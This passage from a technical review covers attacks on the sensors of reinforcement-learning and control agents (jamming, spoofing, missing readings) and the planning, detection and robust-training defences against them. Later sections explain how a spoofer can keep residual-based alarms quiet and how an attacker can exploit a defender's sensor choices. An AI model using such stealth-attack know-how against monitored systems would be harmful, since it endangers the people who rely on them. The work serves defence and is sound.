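Comparison with the timetable still shows that CoLight's cost of unawareness is at least 475 seconds per trip in the Hangzhou 1 case. Sensor attacks can't affect a timetable, so the best achievable guarantee is at least as good as the timetable's 496 seconds. CoLight took 971 seconds under random noise, and the worst attack does at least as much harm. But CoLight can't cope with random noise either, so its trouble doesn't come from mistaking an attacker for chance. MPLight stayed between 309 and 355 seconds in the same case, well below the timetable's result, so not all learned controllers have this weakness.

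Missing sensors give a clearer case of a wrong model. Li and colleagues replaced the readings for traffic from the west, or from both west and east, with zeros. A controller that treats those zeros as real counts has in effect received a false reading of an empty road, rather than no reading. With both directions missing in the Jinan 1 case, CoLight took 699 seconds and MaxPressure, a hand-written rule with no neural network, took 1,060, compared with 428 for the timetable. A hand-written rule isn't brittle in the way a network is, so MaxPressure's failure points to the wrong sensor model. These two directions weren't chosen to do the most damage, and an attacker who could jam any two would do at least as much damage.

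### A defence that fills in the missing traffic

Li and colleagues also built a defence in which a separate network estimates the true traffic from the remaining sensors, recent readings and the previous signal, and passes its estimate to the unchanged controller. Compared with an earlier defence, RobustLight, it cut travel time by an average of 12.75% when sensors were missing, and by 6.77% under noise and attacks.

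The defence's benefit varied between cases. With two directions missing in the Hangzhou 1 case, it cut MPLight's travel time from 868 to 395 seconds, which is better than the timetable. In the Jinan 1 case, travel time fell only from 1,046 to 867 seconds, still twice that of the timetable. The defence also relies on another system to flag bad readings. In one test with half the readings missing, travel time fell from 704 seconds to 386 when that system caught 80% of the missing channels, and to 485 when it caught 60%. The test included no false alarms.

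The estimate also relies on failures being random. The network was trained on ordinary traffic, so it fills a gap with what would usually be there. An attacker who blanks a detector only when traffic is unusual would make the estimate wrong, much as the jammer at the two junctions misled the truck. Li and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

### Policies trained to be safe

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tests attacks on policies that had learned to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. In one task, six agents jointly control a simulated robotic hand. The attacker sees the full state and knows the networks. It changes each number in the readings of three randomly selected agents by at most 0.06. The table gives the safety cost for four training methods, and its last column gives the cost under the most harmful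 of five chosen attacks.

| Training method | Clean readings | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 50.1 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

In the first two rows, random errors do almost no harm and chosen errors of the same size do a lot, as the theory predicts. In the last two rows, random errors do nearly as much harm as chosen ones, and for MACPO the difference of 1.0 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The argument about direction, that random errors mostly cancel out when a reading has many numbers, therefore fails for half of these policies. One possible reason is that HASAC-Lag and MACPO already had the highest costs with clean readings. If a policy already operates close to unsafe states, almost any disturbance may push it into one.

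The most harmful attack raised MAPPO-Lag's reward from 618.7 with clean readings to 626.6, while random errors lowered it to 597.4. An operator who watched only the reward would be more likely to notice the harmless random errors than the attack.

These attacks, too, fell short of the worst case. A higher limit allows every change that a lower one does, so the worst case can't become less harmful as the limit rises. Yet in a test that varied the limit, the attacks did the most harm at around 0.06 and sometimes did less at higher limits. The experiment also can't separate brittleness from a wrong model, because Zhu and colleagues attacked policies that were already trained and didn't train matching ones on random or chosen errors.

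### Training on random losses and testing on chosen ones

A more direct test would be to train a policy on random sensor losses and then let an attacker choose the losses. Few researchers have done this. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, a 2017 paper on "sensor dropout", trained navigation policies on random losses but tested them on random failures, not ones chosen by an attacker.

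Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Admissable*, and they call the area "mostly unexplored". They trained three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and Ant, to move forward without falling. The robots received 11, 17 and 105 numbers as input, respectively. In each training episode, one randomly chosen number was missing throughout, and the policy received a zero in its place and a flag identifying it. The researchers then tested each policy with each number missing in turn and took the worst result.

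They compared this policy with one trained the same way, except that more damaging losses came up more often. If losing one number leaves the robot with a return of 100 and losing another leaves it with 1,000, the first loss comes up ten times as often. The second policy performed better under the worst loss on all three robots, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs. The researchers describe the randomly trained policy's result on the Ant as catastrophic. An average over all possible losses could easily hide this result, because one bad case in 105 barely changes the average.

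Yet an exact planner would perform just as well if it mistook these sensor losses for chance. The flag identifies the missing number, which stays the same throughout an episode, so the planner can work out a separate plan for each case. The plans that give the best average are then also the best plans against an attacker who picks the case. The network fails because it has to learn all the cases with one set of weights and limited practice. On the Ant, each missing number accounts for only about 1% of that practice. Training on chosen losses helps the network because it shifts practice to the cases that need it, which an exact planner would not need.

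The test also leaves out timing. The attacker picks one number before the episode starts and can't change it, whereas the jammer in the other examples waits for the decisive step or blocks query after query. No one seems to have tested a policy trained on random dropouts against such a jammer yet.

### What a robot learns from random faults

In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to cross a simulated 10-by-10-metre maze. In some zones its camera goes black, and in others its lidar (a laser range-finder) returns very noisy distances. They call this adversarial training, but the zones appear in random places, not ones chosen by an attacker. The study therefore shows what a policy learns from random faults, but not whether such training protects against an attacker.

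A lidar policy trained without faults using PPO, a common training method, reached the goal in 83.0% of runs in a clean maze and in 35.2% when the maze had a noisy zone of 7 by 7 metres. Training with noisy zones of 3 by 3 metres lowered the first figure to 68.0% and raised the second to 54.0%. With another method, TD3, training with the same zones made the results worse in every test.

In 100 runs with the large zone, the PPO policy trained without faults reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times, often because the robot stopped moving inside the zone. The fault-trained policy reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times. The difference comes from the reward, which subtracts one point for a crash and a total of one point for standing still until time runs out, so the robot did no worse by driving blind than by stopping.

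Under random faults, that gamble is the right choice given the robot's reward. But an attacker who placed the zone next to an obstacle could presumably turn many successful gambles into crashes. An attacker could instead stall the policy that stops, like the agent at the two doors. Training with random faults can therefore replace one weakness with another, and a designer who wants the robot to stop when it can't see has to penalize crashing more than stopping.

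### Behaviour that training never shaped

The first robot trained only on clean readings, so its stopping in a noisy zone was a by-product of training that happened to be cautious. Similarly, a policy with memory that trains on independent failures of one reading in ten does not learn how to respond to 20 failures in a row, because its training practically never includes such a run.

After 20 blanks at the two doors, an exact naive planner would keep waiting, whereas a network might happen to open a door and so win half the time. But a network may also lose the one guarantee that the planner keeps under jamming, which is that it stays out of bad states. That guarantee depends on taking even a probability of 10⁻²⁰ into account, and learning by trial and error can't do that because the event never comes up.

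An opponent can also search for situations in which a network behaves badly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) did this without altering the victim's readings. The victims were simulated robots that had learned contact games by playing against copies of each other. In one game, the victim must run past an opponent to a finish line. A new opponent trained against the victim, which was no longer learning, with less than 3% of the victim's practice. The new opponent never stood up, but it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

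They then hid the opponent by replacing its position in the victim's observations with a fixed, typical one. With the opponent hidden, the victim won 99% of games against the same adversary, so the adversary had been winning through what the victim observed. Hiding a normal opponent, by contrast, raised that opponent's share of wins to 78%.

The attacker had to search for positions that disrupted the victim's policy, because unfamiliarity alone was not enough. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp also looked unlike anything in the victim's training, but they won less than 1% of these games. Brittleness is the more likely cause of the victim's losses, because a planner with an accurate model of the physics would run past an opponent lying on the ground, whatever aims it attributed to that opponent. Training the victim further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87%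 to about 10%. But Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved victim, and it won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the victim.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar weakness in simpler tasks. A person whose position was irrelevant to a robot's task could still mislead the robot by moving around where it could see them. The robot's network had never learned to ignore the person. Training it alongside people who moved at random didn't remove this dependence. Such training probably does little to correct a dependence that does no harm on average.

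### The six predictions compared with the experiments

1. Small systematic distortions can defeat an agent that does well on average. The results for Ahmed's agents and for MAPPO-Lag agree with this. The cause may differ from the one in control theory, though, because Doyle's example has no brittle network in it.
2. A steady error does more harm than random errors of the same size. None of these experiments tested this with matched sizes. The nearest evidence comes from the MaxPressure rule in the Jinan 1 case, which took 313 seconds under uniform noise but 1,060 with two directions stuck at zero. The stuck readings may also have been further from the truth.
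3. Preparation for physical disturbances doesn't protect the sensors. Gleave and colleagues' victims had trained against opponents that pushed and blocked them, and they lost to one that beat them without contact. This supports the prediction, but only weakly, since they had also trained on the sight of those opponents.
4. Caution helps only against failures that the agent has allowed for. Safety training is a form of caution, and it kept MAPPO-Lag's cost at zero until the errors came from an attacker, which its training hadn't included. This is the best-supported of the analogies.
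5. Memory should help a policy that trains against an attacker. This remains open. Wisniewski and colleagues found that adding memory to PPO lowered success from 69.2% to 58.6% when they trained and tested it with small camera blackouts, but those blackouts were random.
6. An agent can't reliably correct false sensors without enough redundancy. The traffic results are consistent with this. When no other sensor watches the same road, the defence has to guess what is there, and its results range from better than a timetable to twice as slow. A good guess is often enough to set a traffic light, but the theorem concerns certainty, which guesses can't provide.

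## What does an agent that plans for an attacker do differently?

An agent that plans for an attacker judges a sensor query by what it would still learn if the attacker jammed the most useful reading. It may also randomise its actions, check new readings against old ones, or ignore its sensors. In the two-door problem, it guesses immediately and wins half the time, while the naive agent waits forever.

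### Planning around a jammer

Udupa and colleagues work out such plans for the jamming game, in which the agent wants to reach its goal with probability one. They build an augmented game. Each of its states pairs the true state of the world with the agent's belief set B, as in the attacker's problem against the naive agent. In each round, the agent picks a move and a sensor query, the new true state is drawn at random, and the attacker picks a jamming action.

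The attack-aware agent updates B exactly as the naive agent does, but it demands more of a plan. The algorithm that finds its plans has two nested loops. The outer loop keeps a set Y of situations that may still be winnable. The inner loop builds a set R outwards from the goal, adding situations by these rules:

- On the agent's turn, some choice must lead into R, and that choice must keep the game inside Y whichever state in B is the true one.
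- On chance's turn, some outcome must lead into R, and every outcome must stay inside Y.
- On the attacker's turn, every available jam must lead into R.

When R stops growing, it replaces Y, and the inner loop starts again. Once a full pass leaves Y unchanged, Y contains exactly the situations from which the agent can win with probability one.

This algorithm differs from the naive planner's calculation in its rule for the attacker's turn. The naive planner treats a jam as a chance event, so it counts a query as progress if a reading might arrive. This algorithm counts a query only if the agent makes progress under every possible jam. Waiting at the two doors fails that test, so the algorithm discards the starting position instead of counting it as a sure win.

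A choice that is safe for every state in B is guaranteed to be safe only if B contains the true state. Jamming never removes the true state from B, but a single false reading could, so these plans do not guarantee safety against spoofing.

The agent doesn't need a sensor that reports when it has reached the goal. Because B is reliable, the agent knows when a move has some chance of reaching the goal. If it keeps returning to such moves, it eventually reaches the goal with probability one.

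The agent also has to randomise, because the choice that makes progress may depend on which state in B is true. Suppose a lock opens to one of two codes, and even the right code works only half the time. A failed attempt rules out neither code, so B stays the same. An agent that always entered the first code would never get in if the second were right, but one that picks a code at random each time gets in eventually. Udupa and colleagues' strategy therefore gives every allowed choice a nonzero probability.

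### Giving up one query

Udupa and colleagues illustrate this with a game of eight states and five sensors, A to E. From s₆, the agent's only move leads at random to s₀, s₁, s₂ or s₇. The agent then has to tell s₁ apart from s₂ and s₇, because the move that reaches the goal from s₁ loses in the other two. It can choose among four queries, and the table shows the worst outcome of each.

| Sensors queried | No attack | Attacker can jam B or E | Attacker can jam any one sensor |
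|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | State identified | s₁ still distinct from s₂ and s₇ | s₁ confused with s₂ |
| A and C | State identified | State identified | s₁ confused with s₇ |
| B and E | State identified | s₁ confused with s₂ | s₁ confused with s₂ |
| B alone | s₁ confused with s₂ | s₁ confused with s₂ | s₁ confused with s₂ |

Without an attacker, the agent can win with probability one from five starting states, including s₆, and three of the queries work. If the attacker can jam only B or E, the agent can still win from the same five states, but it has to give up querying B and E together. An agent that trusts its sensors might use that query and lose.

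If the attacker can jam any one sensor, every query can fail, and no strategy using the available queries wins from s₆ with probability one. The agent can still win from the other four states. Querying A and E together might let it win from s₆ too, since either sensor separates s₁ from s₂ and s₇ and the attacker can't jam both. The agent has no such query, which shows that the choice of sensors can matter as much as the plan.

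An agent that expects random failures would also give up querying B and E, as long as E can fail in its model. A single failure is enough to cause harm here, because the agent can't wait for a better reading. At the two doors, harm requires an endless run of failures, which the random-failure model rules out.

### A sensor that the attacker doesn't know about

These results assume that the attacker knows about every sensor. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption by giving the agent a hidden sensor. The attacker learns of the sensor when the agent first queries it, and may then need time before jamming it, perhaps to install equipment nearby. At the two doors, one unjammed reading from such a sensor would let the agent win every time instead of half the time.

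In larger games, the agent can lose the advantage of surprise by revealing the sensor too early. The algorithm therefore works backwards, first finding the situations from which the agent wins if it reveals the sensor there, given the attacker's delay. It then makes reaching one of those situations the goal of the game before the reveal. An agent that seeks to win with certainty provably gains nothing by departing from the play the attacker expects unless it also reveals the sensor. The guarantee requires the agent to know the attacker's delay, and it fails if the attacker already knows about the sensor.

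### The worst attack on a fixed policy

Winning with probability one is a strict standard, and many agents care about average reward instead. Zhang and colleagues study this case for spoofing. They show that the attacked value V of a fixed memoryless policy π satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

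Here B(s) is the set of readings the attacker may show in state s, not a belief. The attacker picks the reading ŝ that makes the agent respond worst, counting both immediate and future rewards. To solve the equation, one can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

When the agent follows a fixed memoryless policy, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker's actions are the readings it shows the agent, and its rewards are the agent's losses. Such a process always has an optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness, so the attacker needs neither. Anyone with a model small enough to list every state and reading can calculate the agent's value under the best attack.

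Zhang and colleagues also show that the loss is at most α times the largest shift in action probabilities that a false reading can cause, where α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. This bound motivates a penalty that they add during training, but it is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while the agent can never lose more than 100. The bound is then informative only if no false reading shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point.

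### Why it can pay to act at random

Finding the best policy under attack is harder than finding the best attack on a given policy. A three-state example from Zhang and colleagues shows why. The states form a ring, and at each step the agent either stays or moves to the next state. The attacker can make any state look like any other. The agent earns 1 for leaving S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its total discounted reward is at most 100.

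With accurate readings, the best policy is to leave S₁ and stay in the other two states. The attacker defeats it by making S₁ look like S₂, and S₂ and S₃ look like S₁, so that the agent does the wrong thing every time. The same attack works on any deterministic memoryless policy whose action depends on the reading, which leaves only always staying and always moving on.

| Policy | Attacked value from S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
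|---|---|---|---|
| Best with honest readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Move on 0, 1 or 2 times, drawn at random, then stay | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Zhang and colleagues give the first four rows, and the last two follow from the same rules. No deterministic memoryless policy does as well as the fair coin from every starting state. The attacker knows the coin's odds but not how it will land, and can't change those odds by falsifying a reading. The biased coin does even better, because staying brings a reward in two of the three states.

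The table also shows why a memoryless policy that is best from every state may not exist. To earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, the agent must always stay, but then it earns nothing from S₁, where it could earn 50 by choosing its actions with a fair coin flip.

The policy in the last row needs memory because the agent has to count its moves. Its guarantee across all three starting states is close to the best possible if the agent can't see its rewards. If the attacker always shows the same reading, the agent's choices can't depend on where it started. At most two of the three starting states can therefore lead to a reward at any step, so the average over all three can't exceed 66.7.

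Every policy in the table except the first ignores its readings. This makes sense when an attacker can make any state look like any other, but it would discard useful information if the attacker could only shift readings a little.

### What memory can't fix

An agent that has memory and knows its starting state can earn 100 whatever the attacker shows it. From S₁, it moves on once and then stays, and from S₂ or S₃, it just stays. No memoryless policy can guarantee more than about 61 from S₁. With a known start, the game value is therefore 100, and the naive policy falls from 100 to 0 entirely because it is unaware of the attacker.

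But Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that even with memory, no single policy is best from every state in this example. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S₃ under every attack, and at least 50 from S₁. If it starts in S₁ and the readings are accurate, it must move on at some point, because staying earns nothing. By the first time it might move on, it has seen only readings of S₁ and has always stayed.

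An attacker can create the same history when the true state is S₃ by reporting S₁ at every step. The state remains S₃ while the agent stays, but at some point the agent moves on with some probability. It then gives up a reward and ends up with less than 100, which contradicts the assumption. Memory doesn't help because the attacker can falsify the agent's whole record, not just the latest reading.

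### Closing in on the best guarantee

A designer therefore has to specify how likely each starting state is and solve for that distribution. To do this, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided game, splitting each step in two. They then adapt a search method that Horák and colleagues describe for such games. The search keeps a lower and an upper bound on the game value for every belief, which assigns a probability to each state.

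The lower bound at a belief is the highest return that any agent strategy found so far guarantees there. Each strategy guarantees a return from each state, such as (0, 100, 100) for always staying on the ring. Its guarantee at a belief is the average of these returns, weighted by the probability the belief gives each state. The upper bound starts at the highest conceivable return and falls as the search accounts for what the attacker can do.

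At each belief it visits, the search solves a one-step game by linear programming, using the current bounds to estimate what follows. This tightens both bounds. The search then moves to the next belief that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, weighted by its probability. It stops when the bounds at the starting belief differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε.

The lower bound also gives the agent a strategy that it can follow using only its own actions and readings. The agent doesn't need to know the attacker's strategy, which it would need in order to update a correct belief, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker does something unexpected.

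### When memory on both sides helps or hurts

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested the search on a small game with two decisions. The agent first chooses A or B. A leads to s₂ or s₃ and B leads to s₁ or s₂, with equal probability. The attacker then either reports the true state or passes off s₁ as s₂, s₂ as s₃, or s₃ as s₁. Finally, the agent chooses again and receives a payoff:

- In s₂, B earns 2 and any other choice loses 1.
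- In s₁, B loses 2 and A breaks even.
- In s₃, A or B loses 2 and C breaks even.

With accurate readings the agent would average 1. An attacker without memory can hold that average to 0.25, and an attacker with memory can hold it to 0 even if the agent has memory too. Memory helps the attacker because the best way to report s₂ depends on the first choice. After A, the attacker wants to report s₂ as s₃, so that the agent can't tell the two apart. After B, it wants to report s₂ truthfully, because it can report s₁ as s₂. An attacker who can't remember the first choice has to compromise, for example by reporting s₂ truthfully half the time.

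If the agent ignores the reading and ends with B, it averages at least 0. If it trusts its readings and starts with A, the attacker shows it s₃ when it is in s₂ and s₁ when it is in s₃, and its average falls to −1.5. The attack therefore lowers its average by 2.5 in total, of which 1 is unavoidable and 1.5 is lost because the agent is unaware of the attacker.

In Atari Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, memory had the opposite effect. Kaplowitz and colleagues solved a version 12 decisions long. In the standard game, the agent could play optimally using a fixed sequence of moves, without looking at the screen, so false readings couldn't hurt it. The researchers therefore had the game start from one of two equally likely screens, similar enough for the attacker to pass off either as the other.

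| Atari Freeway | Value |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Attacker and agent both have memory | 0.817 |
| Neither has memory | 0.759 |

When both the agent and the attacker have memory, the agent recovers about 59% of what it loses when neither has it. But the 0.759 figure comes from an approximate method, which may account for part of the difference.

The direction of the effect differs because both sides gain memory at once, and either may benefit more from it. In the small game, only one reading matters, so the agent has nothing to compare it with, while the attacker can adapt its lie to the first choice. In Freeway, the attacker has to keep up a deception over many screens, and an agent with memory can notice when the screens are inconsistent.

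In the small game, memory doesn't weaken an agent's guarantee, because it only adds to the policies that the agent can choose from. An agent with memory can count on 0.25 only if the attacker can't remember the first choice. A memoryless agent can't count on 0.25 even then, because an attacker who knows its policy does just as well without memory as with it. A designer who can't rule out an attacker with memory should plan for 0.

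### An opponent who chooses only once

Some uncertainty about sensors involves no opponent who reacts. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025), an agent faces one of several possible POMDPs without knowing which. One example is a conservation programme for an endangered bird, where experts disagree about the right model. The agent wants the policy with the best worst-case result across the models. It plans as if the model that is worst for its policy were fixed before the start and could not change afterwards.

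Suppose a sensor tells a vehicle which way to turn at a fork, and the sensor is either always correct or always reversed. The vehicle can test it at a junction it already knows, adjust for any reversal, and then take the correct turn. An attacker who can choose at every step whether to reverse the reading would leave it correct during the test and reverse it at the fork. If the two turns are equally likely to be correct, the vehicle can then do no better than guess. A policy designed for a fixed but unknown fault may therefore rely on a test that an attacker can cheat.

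Bovy and colleagues prove that their problem is a special case of a one-sided game. It is simpler to solve because the opponent makes a real choice only at the start. They combine the models into one larger POMDP, so that the opponent's choice of a model becomes a choice of the starting belief. A standard search then finds strategies for the agent and a list of returns for each. A linear program uses these to find the starting belief that is worst for the agent. The dual of that program gives the probabilities with which the agent should draw each strategy.

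The ring of three states has this form if the attacker always shows the same reading and nature picks the starting state. The worst starting belief then gives each state a probability of about one third, and the agent's best reply is to move on 0, 1 or 2 times with roughly equal probability. An agent may therefore need to randomise even against an opponent who never reacts.

Bovy and colleagues also tested their method on RockSample, a problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. The robust policy guaranteed a reward close to what the agent could get if it knew the right model, and far better than the worst result of planning only for the wrong one.

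### What can be solved today

Finding the worst attack on a fixed memoryless policy is no harder than solving an ordinary decision process with the same number of states. Finding the best defence is much harder. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to find if the attacker can falsify observations, so no known method is fast on every such problem. The difficulty comes from the false observations, since the best memoryless defence can be computed efficiently when the attacker can't alter them.

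The algorithm of Udupa and colleagues solves the jamming game exactly, but the number of possible belief sets doubles with each additional state. Their eight-state example has at most 256 belief sets and took 4 to 14 seconds to solve on a laptop. A game with 30 states could have more than a billion. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, although many particular games may be easier.

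For expected reward, the length of the game is the main obstacle. Kaplowitz and colleagues solved randomly generated games with four actions per step:

| Decisions in the game | States | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 seconds |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 37 minutes |

Every two additional decisions multiply the time by roughly 20 to 30. At that rate, a game with 20 decisions would take centuries. The time can be much shorter when some game states behave alike, because the researchers can merge them. This is why the 12-decision Freeway problem took only 2 seconds.

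The problem is still hard when nature chooses only once. Bovy and colleagues could solve a RockSample problem with 99 states and two possible models within an hour, but not the same grid with three models. On a small grid, the robust calculation took about twice as long as solving the models separately when there were two models, and 65 times as long when there were four. Problems tended to be easier to solve when the models differed in how the sensors behave than when they differed in how the world changes. In one version of the bird problem, the search took 21 seconds when the experts disagreed about observations and 52 minutes when they disagreed about transitions.

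All these methods assume an opponent who either sees everything or never reacts, but a real jammer is often somewhere in between. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) presents the first search of this type that provably comes within any chosen tolerance of the solution when both sides lack information. It could in principle give a less pessimistic guarantee than a one-sided game, but the calculation is even harder.

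None of these exact methods comes close to handling a robot that acts on camera images for hundreds of steps. Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest looking only a few steps ahead, or training neural networks to estimate the values that the search now calculates. Either change would let the method handle larger problems, but the agent would lose the proven guarantee.

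## Can the agent tell from the pattern of failures that someone is causing them?

The agent can tell if the attack has to leave a conspicuous pattern and the agent's model includes a cause that would produce it. The two-door game meets the first condition, because the naive agent waits forever for a reading that a jammer keeps blocking. The agent meets the second if it assigns even a small probability to someone causing the failures.

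### A suspicion of one in a thousand

An agent might start with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that a permanent jammer is present. A blank is certain with a jammer and has a 10% probability without one, so each blank multiplies the odds of a jammer by ten. Five blanks in a row raise the odds from about 1:1,000 to about 100:1.

As before, the reward loses 1% of its value with each wait. Let q be the probability that the next query gives a reading, which is 0.9 times the probability that there is no jammer. Guessing now is worth 0.5. Querying once more, and guessing if that fails too, is worth

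0.99 × [q + (1 − q)/2]

Waiting is better than guessing as long as q is above about 1%. After four blanks, q is 8.2% and waiting is worth 0.535. After five, q is 0.9% and waiting is worth 0.499, so the agent guesses. Looking further ahead wouldn't change this decision, because every additional blank lowers q.

Against a permanent jammer, this agent gets 0.48, compared with 0 for the naive agent and a game value of 0.5. If there is no jammer, its suspicion costs almost nothing, since five blanks in a row happen by chance in only one game in 100,000. The size of the prior hardly matters, provided it isn't zero:

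| Prior probability of a jammer | Blanks before the agent guesses | Attacked value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 1 in a million | 8 | 0.47 |
| 1 in a trillion | 14 | 0.44 |
| 0 | never guesses | 0 |

For a learned policy, including a jammer in one training game out of 1,000 plays the role of the prior. Runs of five blanks are then about 100 times as common as under random failures alone, and guessing is nearly always the right response to them. A network with memory could learn to guess after such a run, though nobody seems to have run the experiment.

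Jamming is easy to detect in this game partly because a single reading reveals the answer, so the jammer has to cause a long run of blanks to do any harm. A drone that needs one reading at the moment it picks a landing spot gets no such warning, and its mission has already failed by the time the first failure looks suspicious.

The agent can also gather more evidence, since each wait carries only a 1% penalty. The penalty is necessary because without it, another query would always look slightly better than a guess, and the agent would wait forever even when it was almost certain of a jammer.

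The calculation also assumes that random failures are independent. If they came in bursts, and each failure had a 50% chance of continuing at the next query, every blank after the first would only double the odds of an attack. The agent would then need 14 blanks instead of five.

Finally, guessing is the right response whatever caused the failure, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether anyone is responsible. An agent that didn't account for jammers, but gave a dead sensor a probability of 1 in 1,000, would behave identically. The cause matters only when a fault and an attack call for different responses, as with the possibly reversed sensor in the previous section.

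### When the model contains no attacker

Bayes' rule moves probability only between hypotheses that already have some, so an agent with no attacker among its hypotheses can never come to believe in one. Berk (1966) worked out what such a learner ends up believing, and *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extended the result to agents whose actions affect what they observe. K(θ), the relative entropy of the true distribution of observations with respect to the model's, measures how badly a model θ fits.

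After t observations, the odds of model θ₁ against model θ₂ are roughly the prior odds multiplied by exp{t[K(θ₂) − K(θ₁)]}. The learner therefore becomes certain of the model with the smallest K, which is the closest one it has, even if all its models are wrong.

The truck turns left whenever it has no fix, and a jammer blocks every fix at the right-turn junction and none at the other. Ignoring natural failures, half of the truck's trips have no fix. If its model has a single failure rate for both junctions, the estimated rate will be 50%, which is the correct average. The truck still treats a missing fix as uninformative about which junction it is at, so it keeps turning left on those trips and is wrong every time.

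A log showing the true junction for each trip wouldn't correct this model. Esponda and Pouzo give a similar example of a buyer who sees both the seller's asking price and the value of the goods after every offer. The two are correlated, but the buyer's model treats them as independent. The closest independent model gets each distribution right but omits the correlation, which the buyer needed to know.

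If the truck has such a log and considers the hypothesis that fixes fail only at the right-turn junction, it quickly learns that this hypothesis is true. The hypothesis assigns each trip's outcome a probability of one half, and the best single-rate model assigns it one quarter, so the odds in favor of the hypothesis double with every trip. A prior of 1 in 1,000 reaches roughly even odds after ten trips.

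The agent's own choices also determine what evidence it gets. Esponda and Pouzo weight K by how often the agent takes each action, so it gets no evidence from actions it never takes. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The defender in the paper can use only some of its sensors at each step. It assumes the attacker follows a known policy and picks the sensors that resolve the uncertainty it considers important. In one example, the defender guards a line and keeps checking how close the attacker is to it, so the attacker moves sideways unnoticed and crosses far from the defender. All the sensors work perfectly, but the defender never chooses the ones whose readings would have contradicted its model.

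### Attacks that keep the alarm quiet

Control engineers look for faults by comparing each reading with the one their filter predicted. The difference is the residual, r. Murguia, van de Wouw and Ruths (2017), in *Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, describe the usual chi-squared test, which raises an alarm when

rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r > α

where Σ is the residual's normal covariance. The operator picks the threshold α to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. With one sensor, a rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.58 standard deviations. At ten readings per second, that still means a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

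These false alarms make an attack harder to detect. Murguia and colleagues call an attack hidden if it barely raises the alarm rate, and they calculate limits on how far such an attack can push the system. If the system is unstable without control, there is no limit, because a small error grows by itself and the attacker only has to keep adjusting the readings so that the filter doesn't detect it.

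A spoofer doesn't always need an unstable system to cause a large error with few extra alarms. The vehicle in the section on control theory drifts at random along a line, and a Kalman filter with a gain of 0.618 tracks it. If a spoofer shifts every residual by a tenth of its standard deviation, the alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.04%, but the estimate moves further from the truth every second by 0.1 times the sensor's normal error. After ten minutes, the estimate is off by 60 times that error.

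A test that adds up the residuals over time works better, because the sum would by then be 2.4 standard deviations from its expected value. But the spoofer can go more slowly. If it keeps the sum only one standard deviation off, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches it about 6% of the time, and the estimate is still off by 24 after ten minutes and 60 after an hour.

The attacker must therefore weigh doing more harm against a greater risk of detection. *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2016) treats this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker steers the system as close as possible to a chosen state while keeping the probability of detection at or below a cap. If the cap equals the false-alarm rate, an attacker with too little access can stay within it only by leaving the system alone, so a detector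 can limit attacks even if it never catches one.

The same trade-off applies to jamming. Suppose the truck normally loses 10% of its fixes, and a jammer adds a few more, always at the junction where the truck will guess wrong. The table shows how long, on average, an agent that watches only the overall failure rate would have to wait before the evidence favoured the higher rate by 100 to 1.

| Extra fixes lost per 100 trips | Trips until detection | Deliveries lost by then |
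|---|---|---|
| 4 | 580 | 23 |
| 2 | 2,200 | 44 |
| 1 | 8,500 | 85 |

If a jammer attacks half as often, the jamming takes about four times as long to detect, so it does more total harm before the truck detects it. This assumes that the truck has an exact figure for its normal failure rate. If that rate drifts by a percentage point with the weather, the truck may never detect the less frequent jamming.

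### Illusory attacks

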